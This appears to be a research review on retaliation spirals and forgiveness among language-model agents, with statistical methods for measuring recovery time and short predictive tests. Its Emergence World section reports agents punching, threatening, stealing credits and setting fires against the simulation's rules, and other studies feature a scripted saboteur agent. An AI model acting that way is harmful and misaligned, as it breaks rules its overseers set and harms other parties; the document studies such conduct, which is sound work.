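If old defections prolong a conflict, deleting them from the record might end it. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this on four OpenAI and Google models in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Each model played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers deleted the program's defections from the record of the game, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

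They conclude that deleting the defections made cooperation fall further, but their figures don't support this. Cooperation fell by 5.1 percentage points after the deletion and by 5.4 points in the untouched games.

In the games with a visible history, most of the fall in cooperation comes from including the first round in the average, when the models cooperated before the program had done anything. That round raises the average for the first 14 rounds from about 10% to 17%. The average for the last six rounds was about 9%, so cooperation barely changed after the first round.

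The experiment also couldn't have shown a successful reconciliation, because the program kept defecting and an agent that returned to cooperation would have earned nothing. Liu and colleagues' agents, in contrast, had partners that could respond.

In half the games, the agents wrote reflections that stayed in later prompts even when the researchers edited the record of moves. After the researchers deleted moves from the record, cooperation fell by 9.3 points in games with reflections and by 0.8 points in games without them. In games with an unedited record, the gap was smaller, with drops of 7.8 and 2.9 points respectively. Each figure comes from only 24 games, but the result is still useful for designing an agent's memory, because an agent whose notes call its partner untrustworthy may keep punishing that partner after someone has edited the record.

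### Fifteen days in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more freedom than a repeated game, which offers only a few possible moves. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days, each with a job and more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, trading, voting and writing. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and an agent died if its energy ran out. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the software let agents punch or threaten one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings.

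The researchers ran five of these worlds with the same rules, jobs and starting resources. Four used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models. They ran each version several times, but they don't give the number and report one run of each. They say the outcomes were qualitatively the same every time.

All ten Claude agents survived, and none of them punched anyone, stole or committed arson. All ten Gemini agents also survived, but their crime count kept rising until the end. Every agent in the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds died. Three survived in the mixed world, where crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but there may also have been too few agents left to fight.

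#### Retaliation among the Grok agents

The violence in the Grok world began within hours. At 18:25 on the first day, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, and said, "Pay for that." Anchor punched back within the minute. At 19:33 a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor over unpaid taxes, then stole its credits five minutes later. Anchor called Flora a thief and threatened it in return.

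Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the day. Akkil and colleagues report that these retaliatory chains lasted for the full run, which was short because all the agents died. They say the collapse happened within four days, although one of their tables lists new violations on day six.

By the counting rules for spirals, the excerpt contains two separate quarrels with one retaliation each. When Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back, and when Flora attacked, Anchor responded with a threat. Nothing in the excerpt connects the two quarrels. The phrase "pay for that" suggests that Blackbox was responding to something, in which case the real provocation came earlier. The excerpt therefore shows that the agents retaliated quickly, but not that any one quarrel lasted for days.

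The agents' instructions encouraged some of this. Anchor's job was to create "productive conflict", including through physical confrontation, and Blackbox's instructions were to take what it could. Every agent's prompt also stated that punching or intimidating others could restore its "influence", one of the needs it had to maintain, but that violence was a crime. The Claude agents had the same jobs and prompts but none of them threw a punch, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

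#### Kade and the fires

Kade was a Claude agent whose job was to take risks. Among other Claude agents, it broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, it lived with a Gemini agent, also called Flora, that began burning buildings on day 4. By day 10, Flora had burned Kade's home and the shared library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora ("You burned my home twice") and stole credits from it twice. Those were Kade's only three violations in 4,122 actions.

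Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", a shift in an agent's behaviour towards that of the agents around it. But Kade need not have changed. Nobody burned its home in the Claude world, so its clean record there doesn't show how it would have responded to arson. An agent with a fixed rule of retaliating only after repeated, serious harm would have behaved as Kade did in both worlds.

The retaliation didn't end the arson, and Flora's daily fires reached 12 on day 12. The study's fire counts are inconsistent. The account of Kade's case attributes 56 fires to Flora over the whole run, but a table of violations lists 28 for Flora and 55 for all the agents.

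#### What the logs could show

The researchers have released the logs of the reported runs, which record each action with its time and context. An analyst could use them to compute spiral lengths and recovery times in hours, and compare these with what the agents said when they attacked. Because the agents do not take turns in rounds, the analyst would first have to decide which acts count as defections and how long a peaceful stretch must last to count as a recovery. Quarrels that spread to third parties would need a separate rule, and a quarrel that ends with a death should not count as a recovery.

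Such figures would describe these five runs well, but they would support only weak comparisons between models. The ten agents in a world affect one another, so each world counts as one independent observation, not ten. Attacks were also unusually easy in this environment, and one that took an agent's last credits could be fatal. The agents had an arson tool, which a purchasing agent does not have, and its description listed revenge as a reason to use it. Akkil and colleagues say that their results illustrate what can happen and should not be used to rank models. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

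### Trust carried from one negotiation to the next

An agent can carry forward a single number for each partner instead of remembering every past event. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in sequence, over questions such as where to build something and how much compensation to pay. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail.

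After each game, the agents gave one another trust scores between 0 and 1, and these scores were the only thing they took into the next game. In two of the three scoring methods, the new score was

0.7 × old score + 0.3 × rating for the latest game.

This rule builds in forgiveness. Suppose a supplier that normally earns a rating of 0.8 gets a 0 for one disastrous game. Its score drops from 0.80 to 0.56. If it then behaves as well as before, the gap shrinks by 30% with every game, and after five games the score is back to 0.76. Raising the 0.7 to 0.9 would make the first drop smaller but the recovery much slower.

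In the main setting, the agents usually identified the saboteur by the fifth game, but this alone did not help them reach agreement. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal when the agents chose their own criteria for trust. "Hard bargainers" are honest agents that hold out for more than their minimum.

| Model | Hard bargainers | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions for using them |
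|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

None of the gains from scores alone was statistically significant. The instructions helped Grok in both settings when the scores were informative, but random scores with the same instructions produced no significant gain.

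The failures often came from hard bargaining and had little to do with the saboteur's skill. With two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games included an offer that every honest agent could have accepted. One hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it, and their two votes were enough to block the deal.

A carried-over score can also preserve a mistake. When Gemini scored its partners on a fixed list of behaviours, most of the offers it received from agents with low trust scores came from honest hard bargainers rather than the saboteur. Gemini could not tell from the score alone that its distrust was unfair.

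Sarker and colleagues measured agreement rather than forgiveness. The saboteur never reformed, so the other agents had good reason to keep distrusting it. A researcher could measure how long trust takes to recover by making the saboteur honest after game 10 and counting the games until the others accept its offers as often as anyone else's.

### Updates, resets and summaries

Simulations usually keep the agents fixed throughout, while companies change theirs frequently. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent ran at intervals, starting with no memory and reading files it had written earlier, including a description of itself and rules for how to act. The agents could rewrite these files, and the researchers added new tools and processes during the run, often at the agents' request. An agent that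 started a quarrel in such a system might work quite differently by the time the quarrel ended.

The effect of a reset depends on which agents' records are cleared. Clearing the records of two feuding tit-for-tat agents ends the quarrel, because both start again with cooperation. Doing this once a month would therefore limit any quarrel to a month, compared with an average of about seven months without resets at a 1% error rate. However, the agents would also forget which partners are persistent defectors.

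If only one agent loses its record during an echo, that agent cooperates in the next round. This restores mutual cooperation if it was about to defect, but changes nothing if it was about to cooperate anyway. With two grim-trigger agents, a one-sided reset never restores cooperation, because the reset agent cooperates once, sees its partner defect, and then defects permanently.

Summaries can preserve a grievance after the details are lost. Every prompt in Emergence World listed the other agents under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions", with a level of trust and a reason. A purchasing agent with a similar summary might still read that a supplier is "unreliable" long after the late deliveries have dropped out of its history. If the summary left out that a network fault caused the delays, the agent would lose its best reason to forgive.

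A searchable memory can also revive an old quarrel. Masumori and colleagues built one that links events by meaning rather than by date. If a trading agent had such a memory, a late delivery could bring back a dispute from a year ago, and the agent might treat an accident as the latest in a series of wrongs. An agent that sees only a fixed window of recent rounds can't recall a dispute once it has dropped out of the window.

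A model update changes how an agent responds to its record of past interactions, but not the record itself. The new version might forgive a partner that the old one was punishing, or start punishing defections that the old one tolerated.

A researcher could measure these effects by saving the complete state of two agents in the middle of a quarrel and running many copies. Some copies would continue unchanged, while others would get a new model, an empty record or a summary in place of the full history. Any systematic difference in recovery time would then come from the change. Nobody can rerun the same quarrel in a live system, so the log should at least include the date of every update, reset and rewritten summary, so that an analyst doesn't mistake the effect of a software upgrade for forgiveness.

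## How long must a study run, and how are unfinished spirals counted?

A researcher who studies spirals as they arise has to wait for a provocation and then for the spiral to end. For two tit-for-tat agents with a 1% error rate, the provocation comes after about 50 rounds on average, or ten weeks of daily trade, and the spiral then lasts about 150 more. The worst spirals take the longest to end, so for a long time most of the finished ones are mild.

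### How many provocations are enough?

Suppose a purchasing agent forgives about 30% of provocations, and a researcher wants to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of independent observations is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the expected rate and d is the margin of error. Here that gives 3.84 × 0.21/0.01, or 81 provocations. At one per 50 rounds, they take about 4,000 rounds to collect, which is 16 years of daily trade.

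Even this figure assumes that the two agents are alike, so that the researcher can pool their responses. To measure one agent alone, the researcher needs 81 provocations by its partner, which takes about 8,000 rounds. Reducing the margin of error from 10 points to 5 requires 323 provocations. Distinguishing an agent that forgives 30% of provocations from one that forgives 40% takes about 350 provocations for each agent, and the researcher would still miss the difference one time in five.

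Counting every defection within a spiral would enlarge the sample faster, but those defections are not independent. Provocations within the same pair may also resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of provocations per pair and ρ is the correlation between responses within a pair. With nine provocations per pair and a correlation of 0.2, the researcher needs about 210 provocations instead of 81.

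### One pair for years or many pairs for weeks

The 4,000 rounds can be split among many pairs. Eighty-one pairs could trade for 50 days each and finish in ten weeks. This works well for generous agents, because with g = 0.3 they recover in about three rounds and leave few spirals unfinished.

A 50-round study works badly for tit-for-tat agents. With a 1% error rate, 81 pairs of these agents would have only about 55 provocations, because a pair already in conflict can't start a new spiral. About 11 of the 55 spirals would end within the 50 rounds, and those would last 16 rounds on average, compared with a true average of 150 rounds.

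A single tit-for-tat pair trading for 16 years would have about 20 provocations and recover from nearly all of them. But spiral lengths vary so much that an average over about 20 spirals could easily be off by 70 rounds in either direction, and it would describe only that pair.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers some support for short runs. It compared language models over 10, 20 and 30 rounds of a task in which agents lost nothing by helping, and their ranking stayed mostly the same. Some of the less cooperative models improved only with the extra rounds. But the task gave agents little to retaliate over, and 30 rounds is still short for studying a retaliation spiral.

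A better compromise is to start many pairs and follow each for as long as possible after its provocation. The agents should not know when the study will stop. Yao and colleagues found that their agents became less willing to cooperate as a known final round approached, so announcing an end date could itself cause quarrels.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Suppose a study records nine spirals. Five end after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 rounds, and four are still open when observation stops at round 8. The five finished spirals last 2.4 rounds on average, but that average leaves out the four longest.

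Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, the Kaplan-Meier estimate. At each round in which a spiral ends, the analyst works out what share of the open spirals continued, then multiplies that share by the result so far:

| Round | Open just before | Ended | Share that continued | Estimated chance of lasting longer |
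|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 7/9 × 6/7 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 6/9 × 5/6 = 0.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/9 × 4/5 = 0.44 |

The median is the first round at which the last column falls to one half or less, which is round 5.

The ordinary mean is unknown, because the four open spirals could last another day or another year. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe an alternative that stops at a chosen point. It is the area under the survival curve, which the analyst finds by multiplying the length of each period by the share of spirals still open during it. Up to round 8, this gives

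(1 × 1) + (1 × 7/9) + (1 × 6/9) + (2 × 5/9) + (3 × 4/9) = 44/9,

or 4.9 rounds. The average pair therefore took 4.9 of the first eight rounds to recover, counting unfinished spirals as eight.

When every open spiral stops at the same round, simple counting gives the same answers as the Kaplan-Meier method. The method is needed when observation stops at different times. Suppose one of the four open spirals came from a log that ended at round 4. It still counts as open through round 4, but only four spirals are under observation just before round 5. One of those four ends, so the final estimate is 5/9 × 3/4, or 0.42.

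With only nine spirals, the 95% confidence interval for the share still open after round 8 is wide, from about 19% to 73%. Any estimate beyond round 8 also needs an assumption about how the chance of recovery changes over time. If it is the same in every round, five recoveries in 44 rounds of conflict give an estimated mean length of 8.8 rounds. The true mean is longer if recovery becomes less likely as a spiral continues.

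In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) treated each step of each run as a separate yes-or-no observation and used regression to estimate the chance that the event they were studying happened at that step. The same method could check for hardening in spirals if the event were recovery, because the regression would show whether the chance of recovery falls as a quarrel gets longer.

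The event measured in the paper was giving in to temptation. In 84,540 runs of 20 steps, a language-model agent could take a small reward at any step or hold out for a larger one. The restricted mean time before giving in was 16.5 steps. More than four-fifths of the agents never gave in, so the survival curve stayed above one half and had no median within the 20 steps. The paper nevertheless lists a median of 17 steps, which can't have come from that curve. Similarly, a study in which most spirals were still open at the end could report how many were open, but not how long a typical one lasts.

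Jung and colleagues handled censoring more simply. They recorded the round of an agent's first defection in each ten-round match, and entered 11 if it never defected. The average of these numbers is a restricted mean up to round 11. It can be used to compare ten-round matches, but not to estimate how long agents would have gone without defecting in a longer match.

All these methods assume that the reason observation stopped is unrelated to how the spiral would have continued. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because their condition is getting worse. The same problem arises when a manager switches off a purchasing agent because a quarrel has become expensive. Observation of the worst spirals ends early, so the estimated recovery time is too short.

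### Relationships that end before the quarrel does

A firm may also change suppliers in the middle of a spiral. Statisticians call such an exit a competing risk because it prevents the event under study, here recovery.

Suppose two of the four open spirals really ended at round 4 because a firm walked away. If the analyst treats them as censored, three spirals are under observation just before round 5, and one of them recovers. The estimated share of pairs that have not recovered becomes 5/9 × 2/3, or 0.37, which implies that 63% recover by round 8. Only five of the nine did, or 56%.

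The 63% applies only to a hypothetical world in which no firm can leave, and *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains the same problem for patients. Even in that world, the figure is right only if departures were unrelated to the pair's chances of recovery, an assumption that *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls untestable. The assumption is implausible for trading firms, which are most likely to leave when a quarrel is going badly. The cumulative incidence is a better summary because it gives the share of all spirals that have ended in each way by a given round. Here 56% ended in recovery, 22% ended in departure, and 22% were still open.

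### Quarrels already under way

A study that followed only agents already quarrelling on a given day would include too many long quarrels, because a long quarrel is under way on more days.

Suppose half of all quarrels last 2 days and half last 50, for an average of 26. On any given day, 25 of every 26 quarrels in progress are long ones, and their average length is 48 days. *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies*, which deals with the same bias in surveys, gives the general formula:

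mean length of cases in progress = true mean × (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For tit-for-tat pairs with a 1% error rate, this raises the average from about 150 rounds to about 333.

The simplest remedy is to include only spirals that begin during the study. If the log shows when an older spiral started, the analyst can also add it to the Kaplan-Meier table from the round it had reached when observation began. A spiral first observed in its twentieth round then counts as open from round 20 onward and doesn't affect the estimates for earlier rounds.

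### Can an early result stand in for a late one?

Drug trials often measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes would take years. Blood pressure is then a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. For trading agents, the obvious candidate for a surrogate is the time a pair takes to recover from its first provocation.

Ross Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) sets a strict condition for using a surrogate in place of the true outcome. Once the surrogate's history is known, also knowing the treatment must not help predict the true outcome. Suppose a researcher compares two prompts for a purchasing agent, using recovery time after the first provocation as a surrogate for the length of later quarrels. Among pairs that recovered equally fast, later quarrels must then be equally long under both prompts.

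An agent that forgives only the first defection would violate this condition. It resumes cooperation after the first defection as quickly as an agent that always forgives, but never cooperates again after the second. A language-model agent might behave a little like this if the first conflict stays in its prompt.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that his practical criteria are hard to verify, and match his definition only when the outcomes are yes-or-no. Medical statisticians now usually ask for two kinds of evidence, which Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describe:

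- **Individual level:** pairs that recover quickly from the first provocation also have shorter quarrels later.
- **Trial level:** changes to the agents that speed up the first recovery also shorten later quarrels, and by a predictable amount.

A surrogate can be valid at the individual level but not at the trial level, because a treatment may affect the true outcome by some other route. Manyara and colleagues cite drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors had taken this suppression as a sign of lower risk, but the drugs turned out to increase deaths. A prompt that tells an agent to ignore the first late delivery would likewise speed up the first recovery, but it could cause more trouble later if the partner learned that late deliveries go unpunished.

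Trial-level evidence requires many trials. The case for blood pressure rests on 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. A comparable case for first recovery would need many different changes to prompts or models, with long-term results for each, and it might still fail. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which treatment effects on 52% of surrogates had only a low correlation with treatment effects on survival.

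Experience at online companies is more encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts who use short experiments to predict long-term results. They agreed that short- and long-term effects usually point in the same direction, and that an early reading of the long-term measure is often hard to beat as a predictor. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that in 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The paper suggests that the speed of short tests is worth the lost reliability.

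This supports using first recovery as a rough guide to which of two agents will quarrel less. It gives weaker support for predicting how long quarrels will last, because the experts found that the size of an effect often changes over time. They also said early measures can do poorly when events are infrequent, as provocations are. Effects can also reverse. When Facebook turned off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

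### When the model disappears first

A long experiment needs a model that stays available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated August 5, 2025 stopped working exactly one year later. OpenAI plans to shut down the version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. One year of daily trade is about 250 rounds, enough for about five provocations per pair. To collect 81 provocations in a year, a researcher would need at least 16 pairs trading from the model's first day.

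Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and OpenAI usually promises six months. Sixty days contain about 42 working days, so a tit-for-tat pair in an echo when the notice arrived would have only about a 30% chance of recovering before the model was gone. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for ongoing studies. It keeps the retired models' weights, but outsiders can't currently run them. OpenAI may sell some customers continued access.

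A model's scheduled retirement is a fairly harmless kind of censoring, because the company chose the date without regard to any particular quarrel. The analyst can close the old version's record on that day and count any open spiral as unfinished. This isn't safe if the company switched models because its agent was quarrelling.

Planting provocations removes the wait for errors, and simulating time also shortens the wait for recovery. If a round takes two language-model agents ten seconds, 200 rounds take about 33 minutes, and many pairs can run at once. A model's only information about elapsed time comes from its prompt, so a simulated month may affect its choices much as a real one would. But a simulation won't include a change of manager, a stock shortage or a complaint to a supplier unless the researcher writes it in. Researchers therefore still need some live pairs to check whether simulated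 quarrels last about as long as real ones.

Open-weight models avoid the retirement problem, but they help less if the firms in question use closed ones.

With a closed model, the researcher has to tie each result to a version and repeat the test when the version changes. Manyara and colleagues warn that a surrogate that works in one setting may fail in another, so its validity needs rechecking too. Following 81 pairs with a planted provocation and 81 undisturbed pairs for 200 rounds each requires 64,800 model decisions. The 756 games that Liu and colleagues ran required far more, so a laboratory could repeat the test for each new release. For tit-for-tat agents with a 1% error rate, about a quarter of the spirals would still be open at the end.

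## Can a short test predict how long agents will stay in conflict?

A 200-round study like the one just described takes 64,800 decisions, whereas a ten-round test of one agent takes ten. A firm choosing a purchasing agent would much rather run the short test, but it is useful only if agents that do well on it have shorter conflicts later. No published study appears to have tested this with spiral length or recovery time as the outcome. However, researchers have predicted other behaviour of language models from short tests, and psychologists have long tried to predict divorce from a few minutes of conversation.

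### Designing a validation study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a ten-round test predicts how long trading agents take to recover from a provocation. The study could run like this:

1. Choose the pairs of agents, with the models and prompts that real firms would use, and define provocation and recovery.
2. Have each agent play several ten-round games against scripted partners. Record its leniency, its rate of return and how often it cooperates after exploiting a partner.
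3. Turn these scores into a predicted recovery time for every pair. Store the formula and the predictions where nobody can change them.
4. Start the pairs afresh, with no trace of the test in their prompts, and let them trade for 200 rounds. Plant a defection at a random point.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the test scores compute the recovery times.
6. Compare the errors of the predictions with those of simpler forecasts.

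The researcher can derive the formula from theory or fit it to an earlier group of pairs. If the researcher fits it to the pairs in the study, it will partly reflect chance variation in those pairs and seem more accurate than it is. To find out whether the test works for a model nobody has studied yet, the researcher must also leave some models out of the earlier group entirely.

Whoever computes the recovery times shouldn't know the test scores, because the computation involves choices. In the sixteen-round log, the recovery time of the first quarrel was 4 or 8 rounds, depending on how many peaceful rounds counted as recovery. An analyst who knew that the test had predicted a long quarrel might choose 8 without meaning to cheat.

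The comparison with simpler forecasts shows whether the test is worth running. Here is an invented example with four pairs, in rounds:

| Pair | Actual recovery time | Same forecast for everyone | Forecast from forgiveness test | Forecast from average cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| **Sum of squared errors** | – | 56 | 22 | 13 |

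A common summary is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to the squared error of predicting the average for everyone. The forgiveness test scores 1 − 22/56, or 0.61. The average cooperation rate, which the firm can compute from any log, scores 0.77, so the firm would have no reason to pay for the test.

The two forecasts can differ sharply for real models. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of all 25 models, 71.5%, but it forgave only 4.5% of defections. We would expect short conflicts based on its cooperation rate but long ones based on its forgiveness rate, and only long games could show which forecast is right. A forecast based on the model's developer is also easy to include. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did.

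### Predicting divorce

The psychologist John Gottman and his colleagues at the University of Washington videotaped newlyweds discussing a contentious topic for 15 minutes. They coded how the couples fought, for example whether the partners criticised each other or showed contempt. Three to six years later they checked which couples were still married, and reported that the tapes predicted divorce with 83% accuracy.

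Good Authority's *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions*, a post by a statistician, quotes the journalist Laurie Abraham on how Gottman got such results. For a 1998 study of 57 couples, he gave a computer the coded tapes and the outcomes, and had it find the equation that best separated the divorced, happy and unhappy couples. According to Abraham, he never applied the same equation to new couples, and he fitted a new one for each later paper.

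With so few couples, an equation can easily fit coincidences. If a researcher tries 20 measures with no predictive value, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of significance.

In 2001, the psychologists Heyman and Slep criticised 15 divorce models for not being cross-validated, meaning checked on cases not used to build them. They also built their own model to show how much worse such a formula looks when cross-validated. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* (2024) cites them and agrees that none of the studies it reviews predicted outcomes before they were known. Gottman's institute replies that six of his seven studies were predictive. It counts a study as predictive if the researchers chose the variables in advance, even if they worked out afterwards how each variable related to divorce.

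A forecast can be about past events. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* explains that predictive accuracy depends on whether the model had access to the values it estimates, not on when those values were measured. A researcher could therefore test a formula on old logs of trading agents, provided nobody had used those logs to build the formula.

Abraham also shows why a percentage of correct answers can mislead. Suppose 160 of 1,000 couples divorce, and the formula misclassifies 20% of each group. It correctly flags 128 of the couples who divorce, but it also flags 168 who stay together, so only 43% of its warnings are right. The formula correctly classifies 80% of all couples, but someone who predicted that nobody would divorce would correctly classify 84%.

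If long quarrels between agents were about as rare as these divorces, a firm that used the test to reject agents would have the same problem. Most of the agents it rejected would not have gotten into long quarrels.

*A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002) is the human study closest to forecasting the length of a conflict. It followed 79 couples for 14 years and used early measurements to estimate how long the marriages of those who divorced had lasted. Couples with short marriages tended to show volatile emotion, while those with longer marriages tended to have a neutral emotional style. The model was again fitted after the fact, and it covered only the 21 couples who divorced. Leaving out the other 58 creates the same problem as calculating the average length of spirals from only those that have ended.

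### What researchers have forecast for language models

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, comes closest to a short behavioural test that gives a proper forecast. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in games. Their method needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios per model, and it predicted held-out behaviour with an average R² of 0.51 and a best of 0.70. By the usual definition, an R² of 0.51 means that the typical error was about 30% smaller than it would have been from always predicting the average.

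That study predicted how the models behaved in other game scenarios. Cuhel and colleagues found marked differences between models in forgiveness during repeated games, but the R² doesn't measure how well we can predict how long a conflict will last. A method can predict an agent's next move fairly accurately and still be of little use for predicting its move fifty rounds later.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, measured an outcome less similar to the test. They had 41 open-weight models play six economic games, mostly for five rounds at a time, and then had teams of agents built on the same models work on scientific data. Four teams shared a budget and took turns analysing a synthetic dataset, for example on animal populations, and writing a report. The researchers ran 17,388 of these simulations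 under 3,473 conditions and scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

The table shows how much each score changed when a model was one standard deviation above average on a game, after adjustment for the model's size and its results on three standard benchmarks:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the least effort in the group limits everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
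| Larger withdrawals from a pool that all the teams need | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more of a common resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking more of a common resource when others can punish it | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

The second row is the most consistent, because models that withdrew more did worse on all three scores. Elsewhere, the direction depends on the score. Models that made more effort wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports, so it is hard to label one model more cooperative and expect its work to be better overall.

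The two large figures for quality need particular care. They come from games that differ only in whether players can punish one another, and the effects nearly cancel out, so a model one standard deviation above average in both would gain only 0.13. Large opposite effects often appear when two measures are too similar for a regression to separate. The 3,473 conditions also come from only 41 models, and the regression formula has no separate term for each model's other characteristics, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

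Kumar and colleagues describe their result as a predictive association. They don't report fitting the formula to some models and using it to forecast the reports of others, the step missing from the divorce research. The games are quick to run, though. One round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run, and about 20 rounds gave reliable scores.

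*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the best example to follow when designing a validation study. The researchers trained a predictor on games between 13 leading language models, then tested it on 91 agents that were not in the training data. Student teams had written these agents for a competition with a $2,000 prize. For each new agent, the predictor used up to 16 earlier games to forecast whether the agent would accept an offer, or what offer it would make.

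Shapira and colleagues found that their predictor did better than a simpler approach, in which a large language model read the same earlier games and guessed the next decision directly. Part of the advantage came from a small language model that read each negotiation. The researchers gave the predictor this small model's internal activity rather than its answer. With 16 earlier games, this input improved the ranking of likely acceptances by about 4 percentage points and cut the error in predicted bargaining offers by 14%.

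The forecasts covered only an agent's next decision, and the games were short. The students' agents averaged 6 rounds in the bargaining game and 2.6 in the price negotiation. A researcher could keep the unfamiliar agents and rival forecasts but predict recovery time instead of the next decision.

### From one forgiveness rate to a recovery time

The apology study by Ufeoshi and colleagues supplies rates for a first forecast, from the cases in which one agent had defected alone and apologised. If two copies of a model forgive at the same rate in every round of a quarrel and otherwise play tit for tat, the mean recovery time is 1 divided by that rate, as for generous tit for tat:

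| Model | Forgiveness rate | Mean recovery time (rounds) | Spirals still open after 5 rounds | Mean recovery time if only the wronged agent forgives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 2.2 | 4.6% | 3.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 31% | 8.5 |

A researcher could test this forecast by observing 100 independent conflicts between Mistral agents. If the rate of 0.21 is exact, between 22 and 40 conflicts should still be open after five rounds. A count of 60 would mean that the agents had become less forgiving after the first move, or that they were never playing tit for tat.

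There is already reason to doubt the second assumption for Mistral. A tit-for-tat agent that has just defected against a cooperating partner always cooperates next. In the apology study, GPT-5.5 cooperated in this situation 96% of the time and Gemini 99%, but Mistral only 48%. Many of Mistral's quarrels would therefore go straight to mutual defection, which the forecast does not account for.

An average rate can also hide differences between pairs. Suppose half of all pairs forgive at a rate of 0.90 and the other half at 0.02. Their average is 0.46, the same as Gemini's, which implies a recovery time of 2.2 rounds. But the forgiving pairs would take 1.1 rounds and the others 50, for a mean of almost 26. The rates in the apology study are averages over three sets of payoffs, so the true recovery times could be longer than those in the table even if each rate stayed constant. A short test should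 report a separate rate for each situation it covers.

### Memory

Memory may make the forgiveness rate fall as a quarrel goes on. Liu and colleagues found that cooperation often declined when agents could see more of their history, and each retaliation adds to that history. Suppose an agent forgives at a rate of 0.46 on the first move, and each further retaliation halves the rate. It would get the same score on a one-move test as an agent with a constant rate of 0.46, but about a third of its quarrels would never end.

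A ten-round test could detect a change this fast but could easily miss one that takes fifty rounds. The researcher could instead show an agent an invented record of a long quarrel and ask for its next move. Records of quarrels lasting 2, 10 and 50 rounds would show roughly how forgiveness changes with length, with little compute. The agent might treat an invented history differently from one it had played through, so the researcher would need to compare some of the answers with those from real long games.

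### The partner and the prompt

Results from a test against one partner may not hold against another. *CoopEval* had six language models play social dilemmas in every combination, and cooperation that depended on repeated play fell drastically when the co-players varied. A single-round test would have been even less useful, because all the models always defected in the single-round games and would have had the same score.

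Cuhel and colleagues found that models seemed to favour copies of themselves, but cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own. An agent that cooperates with its copy in a test may therefore do so because it expects the copy to make the same choice, and it may treat a supplier's agent quite differently.

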